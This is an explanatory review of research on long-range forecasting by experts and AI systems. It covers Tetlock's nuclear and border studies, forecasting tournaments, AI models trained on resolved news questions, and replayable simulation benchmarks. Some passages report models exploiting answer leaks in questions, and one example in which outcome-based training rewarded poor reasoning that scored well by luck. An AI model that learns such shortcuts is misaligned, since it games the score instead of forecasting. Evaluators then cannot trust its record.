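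Iran is the obvious near miss. Experts gave it an average 52% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and non-experts gave it 46%, so the experts' advantage shrank when it did not. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power. The experts' advantage, measured as the average gap in scores divided by the standard deviation of the gaps, rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. It fell to 0.36 when the researchers assumed an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired weapons.

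The reply to commentators concedes that the experts' advantage "would vanish fast" if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction in the Arab world and beyond. This is plausible because the experts had given lower probabilities than the non-experts to most of the countries that might have joined in. For example, the experts put Egypt at 4% and South Korea at 5%, while the non-experts put them at 8% and 10%.

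In 1997, the experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the non-experts put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one in those ten years, the experts' average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear use within a century, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record would not have helped anyone choose between them.

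### Why older forecasts add little

Past decades produced plenty of other long-range forecasts, and scoring them would be quicker than waiting for new ones. Muehlhauser tried this and found that most were too poorly recorded to learn much from. Some are vague. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to come into use between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the true figure disagreed substantially.

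Few of the old forecasters stated probabilities. Leaving them out can mislead the people being advised, as it did in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. Vague wording also protects forecasters afterwards. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, note that a forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can always say that the event nearly happened, or that it will happen eventually.

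A correct forecast, even one with a probability attached, is little evidence of skill unless we know how easy the question was. Anyone can correctly predict, for example, that the world's population will keep growing. To judge skill fairly, we need to compare the forecast with answers to the same question produced at the time by a simple rule or a group of ordinary people. The old exercises seldom included either. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have planned to check the results.

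Muehlhauser commissioned a study that aimed to score at least 400 old forecasts, but later advised against drawing major conclusions from it. One problem was that the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

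### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A new tournament can avoid these faults by setting precise questions in advance, but researchers then have to wait for the answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were due to resolve within a few years, and others concerned risks up to 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025.

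On those 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur, which suited such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

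Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening that early, and experts 8.6%. The median superforecaster predicted that 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would be captured directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

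The organisers also checked whether people's accuracy on the early questions was related to their various estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This finding concerns only what people believe about the long run, because the questions about 2100 have no answers yet. Accurate short-range forecasters may still be better than others at long-range forecasting. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening. The best short-range forecasters all say 10%, while half of the others say 0% and half say 20%. Both groups average 10%, so the correlation between short-range accuracy and belief is zero, even though the best short-range forecasters are also the best long-range ones. The correlation would also be zero if the best short-range forecasters were split between 0% and 20% and the others all said 10%, in which case the others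 would be better at long-range forecasting.

The sample also had only thirty-eight questions, which measure individual skill imprecisely, especially when several concern the same technology. This imprecision pulls correlations towards zero. Even so, the people who were right about 2025 did not clearly favour one side of the argument over these risks.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of debate, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either side's views on existential risk. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. When two camps make similar forecasts for the next three years, the results of those years can do little to show which camp is right about 2100.

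More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, when researchers can compare forecasters' accuracy over the first three years with their accuracy over eight. Organisers can score long-range forecasts sooner by rewarding agreement with other forecasters, but the whole group can be wrong.

### Radical scepticism and moderate optimism

Tetlock and colleagues describe two ways of interpreting evidence like this. Radical sceptics think that small accidents change the course of history so easily that nobody can forecast politics many years ahead, and that any apparent success is luck. Moderate meliorists, whose view Tetlock favours, expect some subjects, but not others, to stay predictable for decades.

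Sceptics can fairly complain that the 25-year study favoured the forecasters, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects and the period happened to be calm. They might add that ruling out nuclear weapons in Sweden or Brazil took little insight. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still did better when only the three countries that declared nuclear weapons count as hard cases. That is a weak defence, because scoring only those countries rewards anyone who gave high probabilities. The experts' lower rate of false alarms is better evidence that they could distinguish countries that would go nuclear from those that would not.

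To make the disagreement testable, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that each side bet in advance on how large the experts' advantage will be. In their example, sceptics expect zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and meliorists expect 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both bets are treated as bell curves, the observed advantage of 0.40 would be about 800 times as likely under the meliorists' bet as under the sceptics'.

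But this calculation treats the estimate of 0.40 as exact. The 126 nuclear scores come from 23 countries and groups, and many of them share the same events. If they carry as much information as about 25 independent scores, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2, and the ratio in favour of the meliorists falls from 800 to about 3. With the same margin of error, the border result, where the experts did slightly worse than the non-experts, favours the sceptics by about 2 to 1. A reader who started at 50% would end up about 62% confident in the meliorists' view. Even that is generous to the meliorists, because the example bets were written after the results were known.

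The difference between the two subjects is still informative because it has a reasonable explanation. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues credit the political scientist Daniel Treisman with the idea that expertise helps most when events follow causes regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. This idea resembles Kahneman and Klein's condition that an environment must be regular before experience can produce skill. Building a bomb requires particular technology and a government that wants one badly enough to withstand outside pressure, while borders move for many reasons that differ from case to case. A military crisis depends on accidents and personalities, so it is probably more like a border dispute than a weapons programme.

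The evidence therefore seems to favor moderate optimism, but it offers limited support for using quick forecasts to choose strategic advisers. The nuclear experts stood out for their knowledge of the subject, and the study did not measure their general skill at short-range forecasting. The direct evidence on that skill is still the correlation of about 0.5 from Expert Political Judgment, over horizons of a few years.

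### Forecasting an event and choosing an action

All these studies asked people what would happen, not what anyone should do. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, doubts that yes-or-no events are the right thing to score, because a good theory predicts different results under different conditions. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to war on a scale not seen since 1945, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Western and Central Europe's major powers did not fight one another. Poast thinks the forecast may have been quite accurate on its own terms, but nobody knows what Europe without NATO would have looked like, so it is hard to call the forecast either right or wrong.

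Tetlock and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They imagine a policymaker who learns that Iran has a 30% chance of becoming a nuclear power. She would find it far more useful to know how that chance would change if the United States eased sanctions, or if it tightened them and threatened an attack. They describe a wide gap between what probability forecasters can offer and what specialists in world politics need.

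A good forecast can also score badly because someone acts to change the outcome. Iraq was secretly trying to build a nuclear bomb in 1988, and a forecaster who gave it a high chance of succeeding lost points when it failed. The programme ended because of the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. The forecaster may have judged Iraq's efforts correctly but failed to foresee the war, or may have overrated those efforts. The Brier score is the same in both cases, but a government deciding whether inspections work needs to know which is true.

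A forecaster can be right by predicting the decision an adviser would have to advise on. The 1997 forecaster who expected India, Pakistan and North Korea to acquire nuclear weapons was less sure about the Middle East. Iran, Iraq and others had the means, but Israel and the United States were watching and would make it difficult to build a bomb. That was reasonable to assume in a forecast, but an adviser to the American government could not have assumed it, because the government had to decide how difficult to make building a bomb, and at what risk of war.

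## AI forecasters trained and tested on questions that resolve quickly

Tetlock's forecasters waited up to 25 years for their scores. Outcome-based training of AI models avoids the wait by using events that have already happened, so one training run can cover thousands of questions. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Tests on other kinds of question have given mixed results.

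### Turning old news into practice questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a training set of 52,183 questions from about 248,000 news articles. One language model read each article and wrote up to three questions that the article answered. A typical question asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model discarded questions that the article did not clearly settle, kept the best of the rest and removed any hints. About 7% of the candidate questions remained after these steps.

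More than 40% of the questions selected for the set contained the answer in their text. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 questions without removing these leaks, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 30,000 questions without the leaks improved the model's forecasting, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved it more.

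Later information can also leak through the news that a model reads while forecasting. Publishers update old articles, and a search engine's ranking of pages can reflect events after the cutoff. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly archives and gave the model nothing published in the last month before the result. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model make up to three web searches per question, read pages and look up financial data. Filters blocked anything from after the cutoff. Their 2,113 training questions came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and the cutoffs fell 7 to 90 days before the result.

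For a yes-or-no question, developers can use a proper scoring rule directly as the reward. An open-ended question is harder because the model has to find an answer as well as state its confidence in it. Chandak and colleagues started with a rule that gives a model with confidence *q* in its answer 1 − (1 − *q*)² points if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. At 10% confidence, a right answer gains 0.19 points and a wrong one loses 0.01, so the model gains little by naming an unlikely answer. A model trained on this rule answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding one point for every right answer raised the 0.19 to 1.19 and cut the non-answers to about 4%, with no loss on the original score. A strategic adviser that didn't mention unlikely possibilities would also miss many of the dangerous ones.

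### What the training improves

Before training, the model in *Future-as-Label* did hardly better than answering 50% to every question. Turtel and colleagues trained it on forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested it on later ones, with horizons from days to several weeks. The table gives its scores on the 293 Metaculus questions and on 500 questions the team generated.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Brier score, team's questions | Calibration error, Metaculus | Calibration error, team's questions |
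|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Untrained, combining seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.229 | 0.186 |
| Untrained, seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Trained | 0.179 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 0.060 |

The trained model clearly beat the larger one, but much of the gain may have come from calibration. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and miscalibration adds the average square of those gaps to the Brier score. The untrained model's calibration error on the Metaculus questions was 0.218, so miscalibration added at least 0.218², or about 0.047, to its score. Correcting its probabilities, without any better sense of which events were likelier, would therefore have lowered its score to about 0.20, achieving roughly 70% of the improvement that came from training.

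The trained model's score of 0.198 on the team's own questions may also be less impressive than it looks. Always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.204 on another of the team's test sets. If events happened about as often in this set, the model did only slightly better than the base rate. Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the data, but they have published the model and the questions so that others can check the results.

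Afifi and colleagues report that their trained model beat Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model that costs about twenty times as much to run, on a set of 265 questions. The trained model scored 0.254 and Opus 0.256, where lower is better. A gap of 0.002 on so few questions is far too small to show which model forecasts better, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Because the scoring treated a refusal to answer as 50%, a system that refused every question would have beaten both models. The market price scored 0.189. On the 104 questions where bettors were least sure, the trained model scored 0.274 and the market 0.232.

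Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained model also submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79%. But seeing the market price helped more than training did. Models with access to it scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and hiding it worsened the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 on the same questions. A government choosing between a blockade and a strike is unlikely to find an active market on how each would turn out.

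One of their examples shows how poor reasoning can earn a good score. The trained model had to estimate the probability, as of 11 June 2026, that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filters rejected the pages it tried to read, so it relied on material about the 2024 election campaign. It listed as uncertain whether Trump would change his approach "if elected 2024". No meeting took place, so its answer of 20% earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Outcome-based training can reinforce this kind of reasoning.

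### Tests outside the training set

If the training teaches a general skill, it should help with questions from other sources, in other formats and on other subjects. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on 302 questions from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. The model, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got a better Brier score than an OpenAI model with 120 billion. Its calibration (how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy) also improved on tests of factual recall and scientific reasoning, which involve no prediction. This is good evidence of transfer, but only of calibration and not of other forecasting skills.

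Other skills carried over less well. Training only on open-ended questions, such as who will be the next prime minister, did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training set. Since practice with one question format did not help with another, practice with either may not help a model judge a strategic decision such as a blockade.

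For longer horizons, Chandak and colleagues could check only whether forecasts were consistent. Suppose a model puts the chance of a ceasefire by the end of 2027 at 40% and by the end of 2028 at 30%. These forecasts contradict each other, because any ceasefire reached by the end of 2027 also counts as one reached by the end of 2028. A bettor could profit from the contradiction whatever happened. On questions running up to 2028, training improved the model's score on a measure of such contradictions by 44%. Earlier research found that consistent models also tend to forecast better, but consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who thinks war is impossible in every year is also consistent.

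Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, trained models to forecast share prices one to 126 trading days (about six months) ahead. They scored each forecast from 0 to 100 on how well it predicted the direction and size of the move. Training raised their larger model's score from 27.4 to 54.7, above every leading model they tested. But they had used the outcomes to select cases, keeping only those in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. On all 412 candidate cases from the latest period, the larger model scored 35.2, a simple rule based on recent price trends scored 28.3, and a smaller trained model scored 25.9.

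Testing an adviser on past crises with clear warning signs would inflate the adviser's score in the same way. Guo and colleagues also found that the leading models' scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points as the test period approached the present, while the simple rule's score held steady. The most likely explanation is that the models' training data covered some of the earlier price movements.

### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

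Live tests avoid these problems because the events have not happened yet. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, noted in May that most claims of AI matching the best humans had relied on already resolved questions, and that large live tests had not reliably reproduced those results. The live evidence has become much stronger since then.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* fill in a template with statistics. One example, from the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether riots in the Philippines will be more frequent than usual over a 30-day period. *Market questions* come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and more often call for judgment about unusual events.

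In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the leading systems with superforecasters. If the top system, Cassi AI's, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. The results therefore don't establish a difference in accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, but they don't prove that the two are equally accurate either. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

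The human side of the comparison is out of date because the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on the newer ones. It planned to collect new forecasts from them in autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *Not So Fast* that some market questions are easy to research, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It also objected that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mostly recycle market prices. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market scores, supports the second objection. It found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

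In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August an AI system called laertes was leading the summer cup with 661 points, compared with 621 for the best human, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reports these summer standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville works with Preseen but had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. Luck can affect the rankings a lot over only fifty questions, and only two of the humans in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

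FutureEval, also run by Metaculus, makes a more careful comparison between the combined forecasts of the ten best AI systems and those of ten professional forecasters. For each question, it divides the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The score is the average over all questions. A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

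| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In spring 2026 the two teams answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus gives the AI team's score a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. This implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either team. Four of the ten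 professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

Together, these contests make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Some uncertainty remains about this, but much less than about how useful the same skill is on other questions.

### Conditional questions and progress in AI

Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which are closer to advice than ordinary questions are. The systems did significantly worse on the conditional questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with people at the institute. Alexander says the systems did not seem to fully understand these questions.

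The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compared with an average intelligent person. The institute is working on a new test that should give a better measure within months.

Such tests need a lot of questions because many of the conditions never come true. If one in five comes true, it takes about 3,300 questions to get the 659 scored cases needed to detect a ten-point error. Conditions that interest governments, such as a blockade or the collapse of an alliance, come true much less often.

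Forecasters might be able to build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. Alexander's example is whether electing Democrats harms the economy, given that voters may elect them because the economy is already bad. The forecaster could specify the earlier state of the economy, whether there is a war with Iran, and other circumstances, and then change only the winner. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to work through but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. The method is hard to check against real events because only one of the 1,024 combinations can occur in each case. The institute is therefore turning to a strategy game that it can reload and play again.

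Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, even with quick results to learn from. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave AI a low chance of winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, which it later won. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI has since solved one of these seven famous mathematical problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In February 2026, superforecasters' median prediction was that AI would beat them on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems had probably drawn level with them by July.

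A single example proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. A list of failures also leaves out the forecasts that were right, and some of the experts Alexander mentions doubt that there is a problem. Still, so many errors in the same direction suggest that the forecasters relied too heavily on past rates of progress in a field that was speeding up. A good average score across many subjects can hide such an error. An adviser with an excellent record could make the same mistake about a crisis involving a new weapon, where past cases are also a poor guide.

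### Choosing ventures and choosing experiments

Two other tests are closer to real decisions because forecasters must judge which of several options is best. In one tournament, language models and people ranked 30 ventures from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how successful they expected them to be. The models made 870 comparisons, enough to cover each of the 435 possible pairs twice. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, while the correlations for people ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. If the scores follow bell curves, the best model would pick the more successful of two random ventures about 77% of the time, compared with 51% to 65% for the people.

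The 870 comparisons share only 30 outcomes. If the ventures were a random sample of such projects, the 95% range for the best model's correlation would be about 0.52 to 0.87. Choosing the best of several models after seeing the results also inflates that correlation. The sample is too small to show whether the models would miss rare, very large successes, as Felin's venture capital investors did.

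Kickstarter campaigns last 60 days at most, so their results come quickly. The results show how much money a venture attracted, but not whether it will deliver its product or still exist in five years. Every venture in the tournament produced a result, including those the models ranked last, so the evaluators could see how the rejected options turned out, which isn't possible with strategic decisions.

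*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested choices that affect what the chooser learns next. A model or a human expert designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill did not decide the outcome. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

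This is better evidence about decision-making than a forecasting score, because the model had to decide what was worth finding out and change its plans as results came in. An adviser in a crisis has to do the same. But the experiments gave results quickly, and a badly chosen experiment wasted only computing power.

### How far ahead the scores reach

The table lists the longest horizons in the main tests.

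| Test | Time until the result | What the evaluators scored |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Days to several weeks | Yes-or-no news events |
| Afifi and colleagues | 7 to 90 days | Yes-or-no Polymarket questions |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 (Metaculus) | Under five months | News events and statistics |
| Guo and colleagues | Up to about six months | Share prices |
| ForecastBench (Forecasting Research Institute) | Up to a year in the published examples | Statistics and market questions |
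| Chandak and colleagues, questions up to 2028 | No results yet | Consistency only |

Even the one-year figure for ForecastBench overstates how long a new system's forecasts are tested before it is ranked. The figure is based on a September 2025 question about whether expected inflation would be higher twelve months later. But a new system can enter the main ranking 50 days after its developers submit it, so its initial position reflects only what has become known in that time.

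Developers cannot extend the horizon just by collecting more questions. The test events must be later than the model's training text, so a model released in 2026 cannot have a five-year record until 2031. By then its developers will have replaced it many times. They could score a 2021 model over five years today, but it would be far weaker than current systems, and its record would be little evidence of how well they forecast.

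Expert Political Judgment found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's short-term forecasting skill and their skill over three to five years. No comparable figure exists for AI systems. The published scores therefore support trusting the best AI systems on events a few months away, and perhaps up to a year. They do not measure how accurate those systems are over five or ten years, or how well they would choose between a blockade and a strike.

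## Simulated worlds that can be replayed for outcomes

Real history shows only the outcome of the decision that was made. In a computer simulation, an evaluator can save the state of a world, see how it turns out, then rerun it from that point with different luck or a different policy. In 2017 the American agency IARPA proposed having people read reports on *Civilization* games between computer players and forecast how events would have gone under other conditions. Rerunning the games under those conditions would show whether the forecasts were right. The Forecasting Research Institute has now built a test of this kind for AI systems, ForecastBench-Sim.

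### Saving a world and running it again

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) presented a first version of *ForecastBench-Sim* in June. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which computer players found cities, research technologies, make treaties and fight. Each game pauses at turn 60. The forecaster reads a text report on every civilisation's treasury, territory, army and recent history, then answers questions such as how many cities the Komi civilisation will have at turn 240. The game then continues, and the June version scored each forecast against that single continuation.

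A single continuation still leaves a lot to luck. The November version, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), therefore runs each saved state 1,000 times with different random events. If a city falls in 300 of these replays, its true chance of falling is about 30%. Writing *q* for that share and *p* for the forecast, the score is

(p − q)²

which is the expected Brier score with the unavoidable part, *q*(1 − *q*), taken away. A perfect forecast scores zero.

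With 1,000 replays, the estimate of a 30% chance has a margin of error of about three percentage points. An evaluator can therefore detect a ten-point error on a single question, whereas with real events it takes about 659 cases to tell an adviser who is off by ten points from an accurate one. The replays are also quick. A thousand runs of one simulated city take under two minutes, and 8,000 runs of Freeciv took about three hours on 27 cloud machines. But a thousand replays of one game still test advice in only one situation. The November paper uses eight Freeciv games, so its results could change with a different eight.

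### Rare events and untried options

An event with a 1% chance should happen in about ten of 1,000 replays, so researchers can score a forecast of it without a long wait. For their rare-event test, Lee and colleagues used Micropolis, an open-source release of the 1989 city-building game SimCity, and let the cities run without a mayor. Of 3,000 questions about disasters, population and other topics, 940 concerned events that happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them, and 826 concerned events that happened in none. By the rule of three, the true chance of each event in the second group could still be as high as 0.3%.

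Replays also make conditional questions easier to score. In Freeciv, the forecaster answers a question, learns one fact about the next 30 turns, and answers again. The fact might be that a civilisation lost three cities. The correct second answer is how often the event in question happened in the replays where that fact was true. The fact had to be true in at least 100 of the 1,000 replays.

A civilisation that loses three cities was probably weak already, so the conditional answer does not show what losing them changed. To measure that, an evaluator has to change only one thing in the saved state. In June, Lee and colleagues tried this by giving a civilisation 500 gold or changing its government to a republic. The November paper uses the same method in an epidemic simulator called Starsim, with 1,000 replays for each option. The forecaster reads about the first 20 days of an outbreak among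 5,000 people. On day 21, some of these people receive a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.

The table gives the median number of new infections between day 20 and day 40 in two of the outbreaks. Each infected person initially infects about 1.8 others in the slow outbreak and about 3.9 in the fast one.

| Share of people vaccinated | Slow outbreak | Fast outbreak |
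|---|---|---|
| None | 1,669 | 865 |
| 25% | 863 | 655 |
| 50% | 388 | 449 |
| 90% | 55 | 139 |

Vaccinating half the population cuts median infections by about 1,280 in the slow outbreak but only about 420 in the fast one, where 3,994 people had already caught the disease by day 20. An evaluator could not measure these causal effects from a single real epidemic. The evaluator could also use this method to catch the hypothetical adviser who kept recommending blockades when strikes would have worked more often, simply by replaying the crisis with a strike instead.

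### How 24 language models did

Lee and colleagues gave the same tests to 24 language models and compared them with simple rules based on the other simulated worlds. For a yes-or-no question, the rule uses the base rate for the same question in the other cities or games. For an amount, it adds the typical change in the other worlds to the current value. The rules' predictions don't change after a fact is revealed or a vaccination takes place.

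Lower scores are better in the table, but each row has its own scale.

| Task | Best model | Simple rule | Models that beat the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, events with a 5–95% chance | 0.043 | 0.071 | 17 of 24 |
| City, rare events | 0.048 | 0.124 | 16 of 24 |
| City, amounts | 0.027 | 0.037 | 11 of 24 |
| Freeciv, events with a 5–95% chance | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv, rare events | 0.151 | 0.268 | 9 of 24 |
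| Freeciv, amounts | 0.402 | 0.070 | 0 of 24 |
| Freeciv, after a revealed fact | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic, no vaccine | 0.227 | 1.681 | 19 of 24 |
| Epidemic, with vaccine | 0.178 | 2.864 | 23 of 23 |

The models did worst at Freeciv, which is the closest of the three to international politics. For ordinary events in Freeciv, the best model's typical error (the square root of its score) was about 32 percentage points, compared with 27 for the base rate. In the city game, the best model's typical error was about 21 points, and the base rate's was again 27.

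The Freeciv base rates come from seven other games, each played 1,000 times under the same rules. No government has a comparable record of its own crises, so a model that does worse than the Freeciv base rates might still do better than the base rates a historian could compile.

The result is still poor, because the models also lost to much cruder rules. Answering 50% to every question scored 0.075, although this rule benefited from how Lee and colleagues selected the questions, which spread the true chances evenly between 5% and 95%. But the models also had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, which the selection cannot explain. The correlation between forecasts and true chances was 0.19 overall and no higher than 0.27 for any model, compared with 0.47 for the base rate.

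All the models overestimated the probability of rare events. In the city game, these events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In Freeciv, the true average was 2% and the forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. More capable models overestimated by less in the city game. A government told that the chance of an attack is one in five, when it is really one in fifty, might take a dangerous precaution.

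Part of this overestimation comes from selecting questions by their true chance. Anyone with incomplete information will rate some unlikely events too high and some likely events too low, and a set of only unlikely events captures just the first kind of mistake. The Freeciv base rate also averaged 17% on the rare events, not far below the models' 21%. On 50 questions about nearly certain events, the models' forecasts were much too low. Their main problem in Freeciv therefore seems to be that they distinguish poorly between likely and unlikely events, more than that they overestimate disasters in particular.

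When a new fact should have moved a forecast noticeably, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. Only seven of the 24 models scored better on average after learning the fact. They did worst when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question. For example, after learning that a civilisation had lost three cities, they misjudged how much this changed its chances of having a given number of cities later.

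The models' starting forecasts were so far off that even perfect updating would not have made up for the error. A forecaster who started with the true probability and then ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015, far better than the best model's 0.089.

The vaccination results are more encouraging. Of the 23 models, 22 did better than they would have by reusing their own no-vaccine forecasts, so they took account of the vaccine. But the score combines the prediction of the outbreak with the prediction of the vaccine's effect, and a model could score well by predicting only the outbreak accurately. When there was no vaccine, a textbook set of epidemic equations using only numbers printed in the report beat 17 of the 24 models, so those models had enough information to do better.

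### When more capable models forecast worse

In May, three members of the same team reported a more worrying result in *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). They asked models to predict amounts such as the size of a treasury or the number of people with measles. They then ranked the models by capability, using an index that combines many public benchmarks, and compared that ranking with forecast accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

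| Data | Time ahead | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeciv | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Freeciv | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| US house prices from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |

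In Freeciv and the measles data, the more capable models forecast better at short horizons and worse at long ones. Someone who picked a model for its accuracy on measles two weeks ahead would have tended to get a worse forecast for twenty weeks ahead. If strategic questions behave the same way, a government that chooses an adviser by their short-range record could choose the wrong one.

The reversal seems to require accelerating growth followed by a sudden fall. Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure stopped them, and found a correlation of −0.62. When they replaced the exponential growth with a straight line and kept the sudden fall, the correlation was +0.61. Influenza, which rises less steeply than measles, showed no reversal. In Freeciv, treasuries, territory, population and city counts can all collapse, and the more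 capable models did worse on each of these at the longest horizon. They did slightly better on the number of known technologies, which cannot fall, and on a civilisation's overall score, which rarely falls for long.

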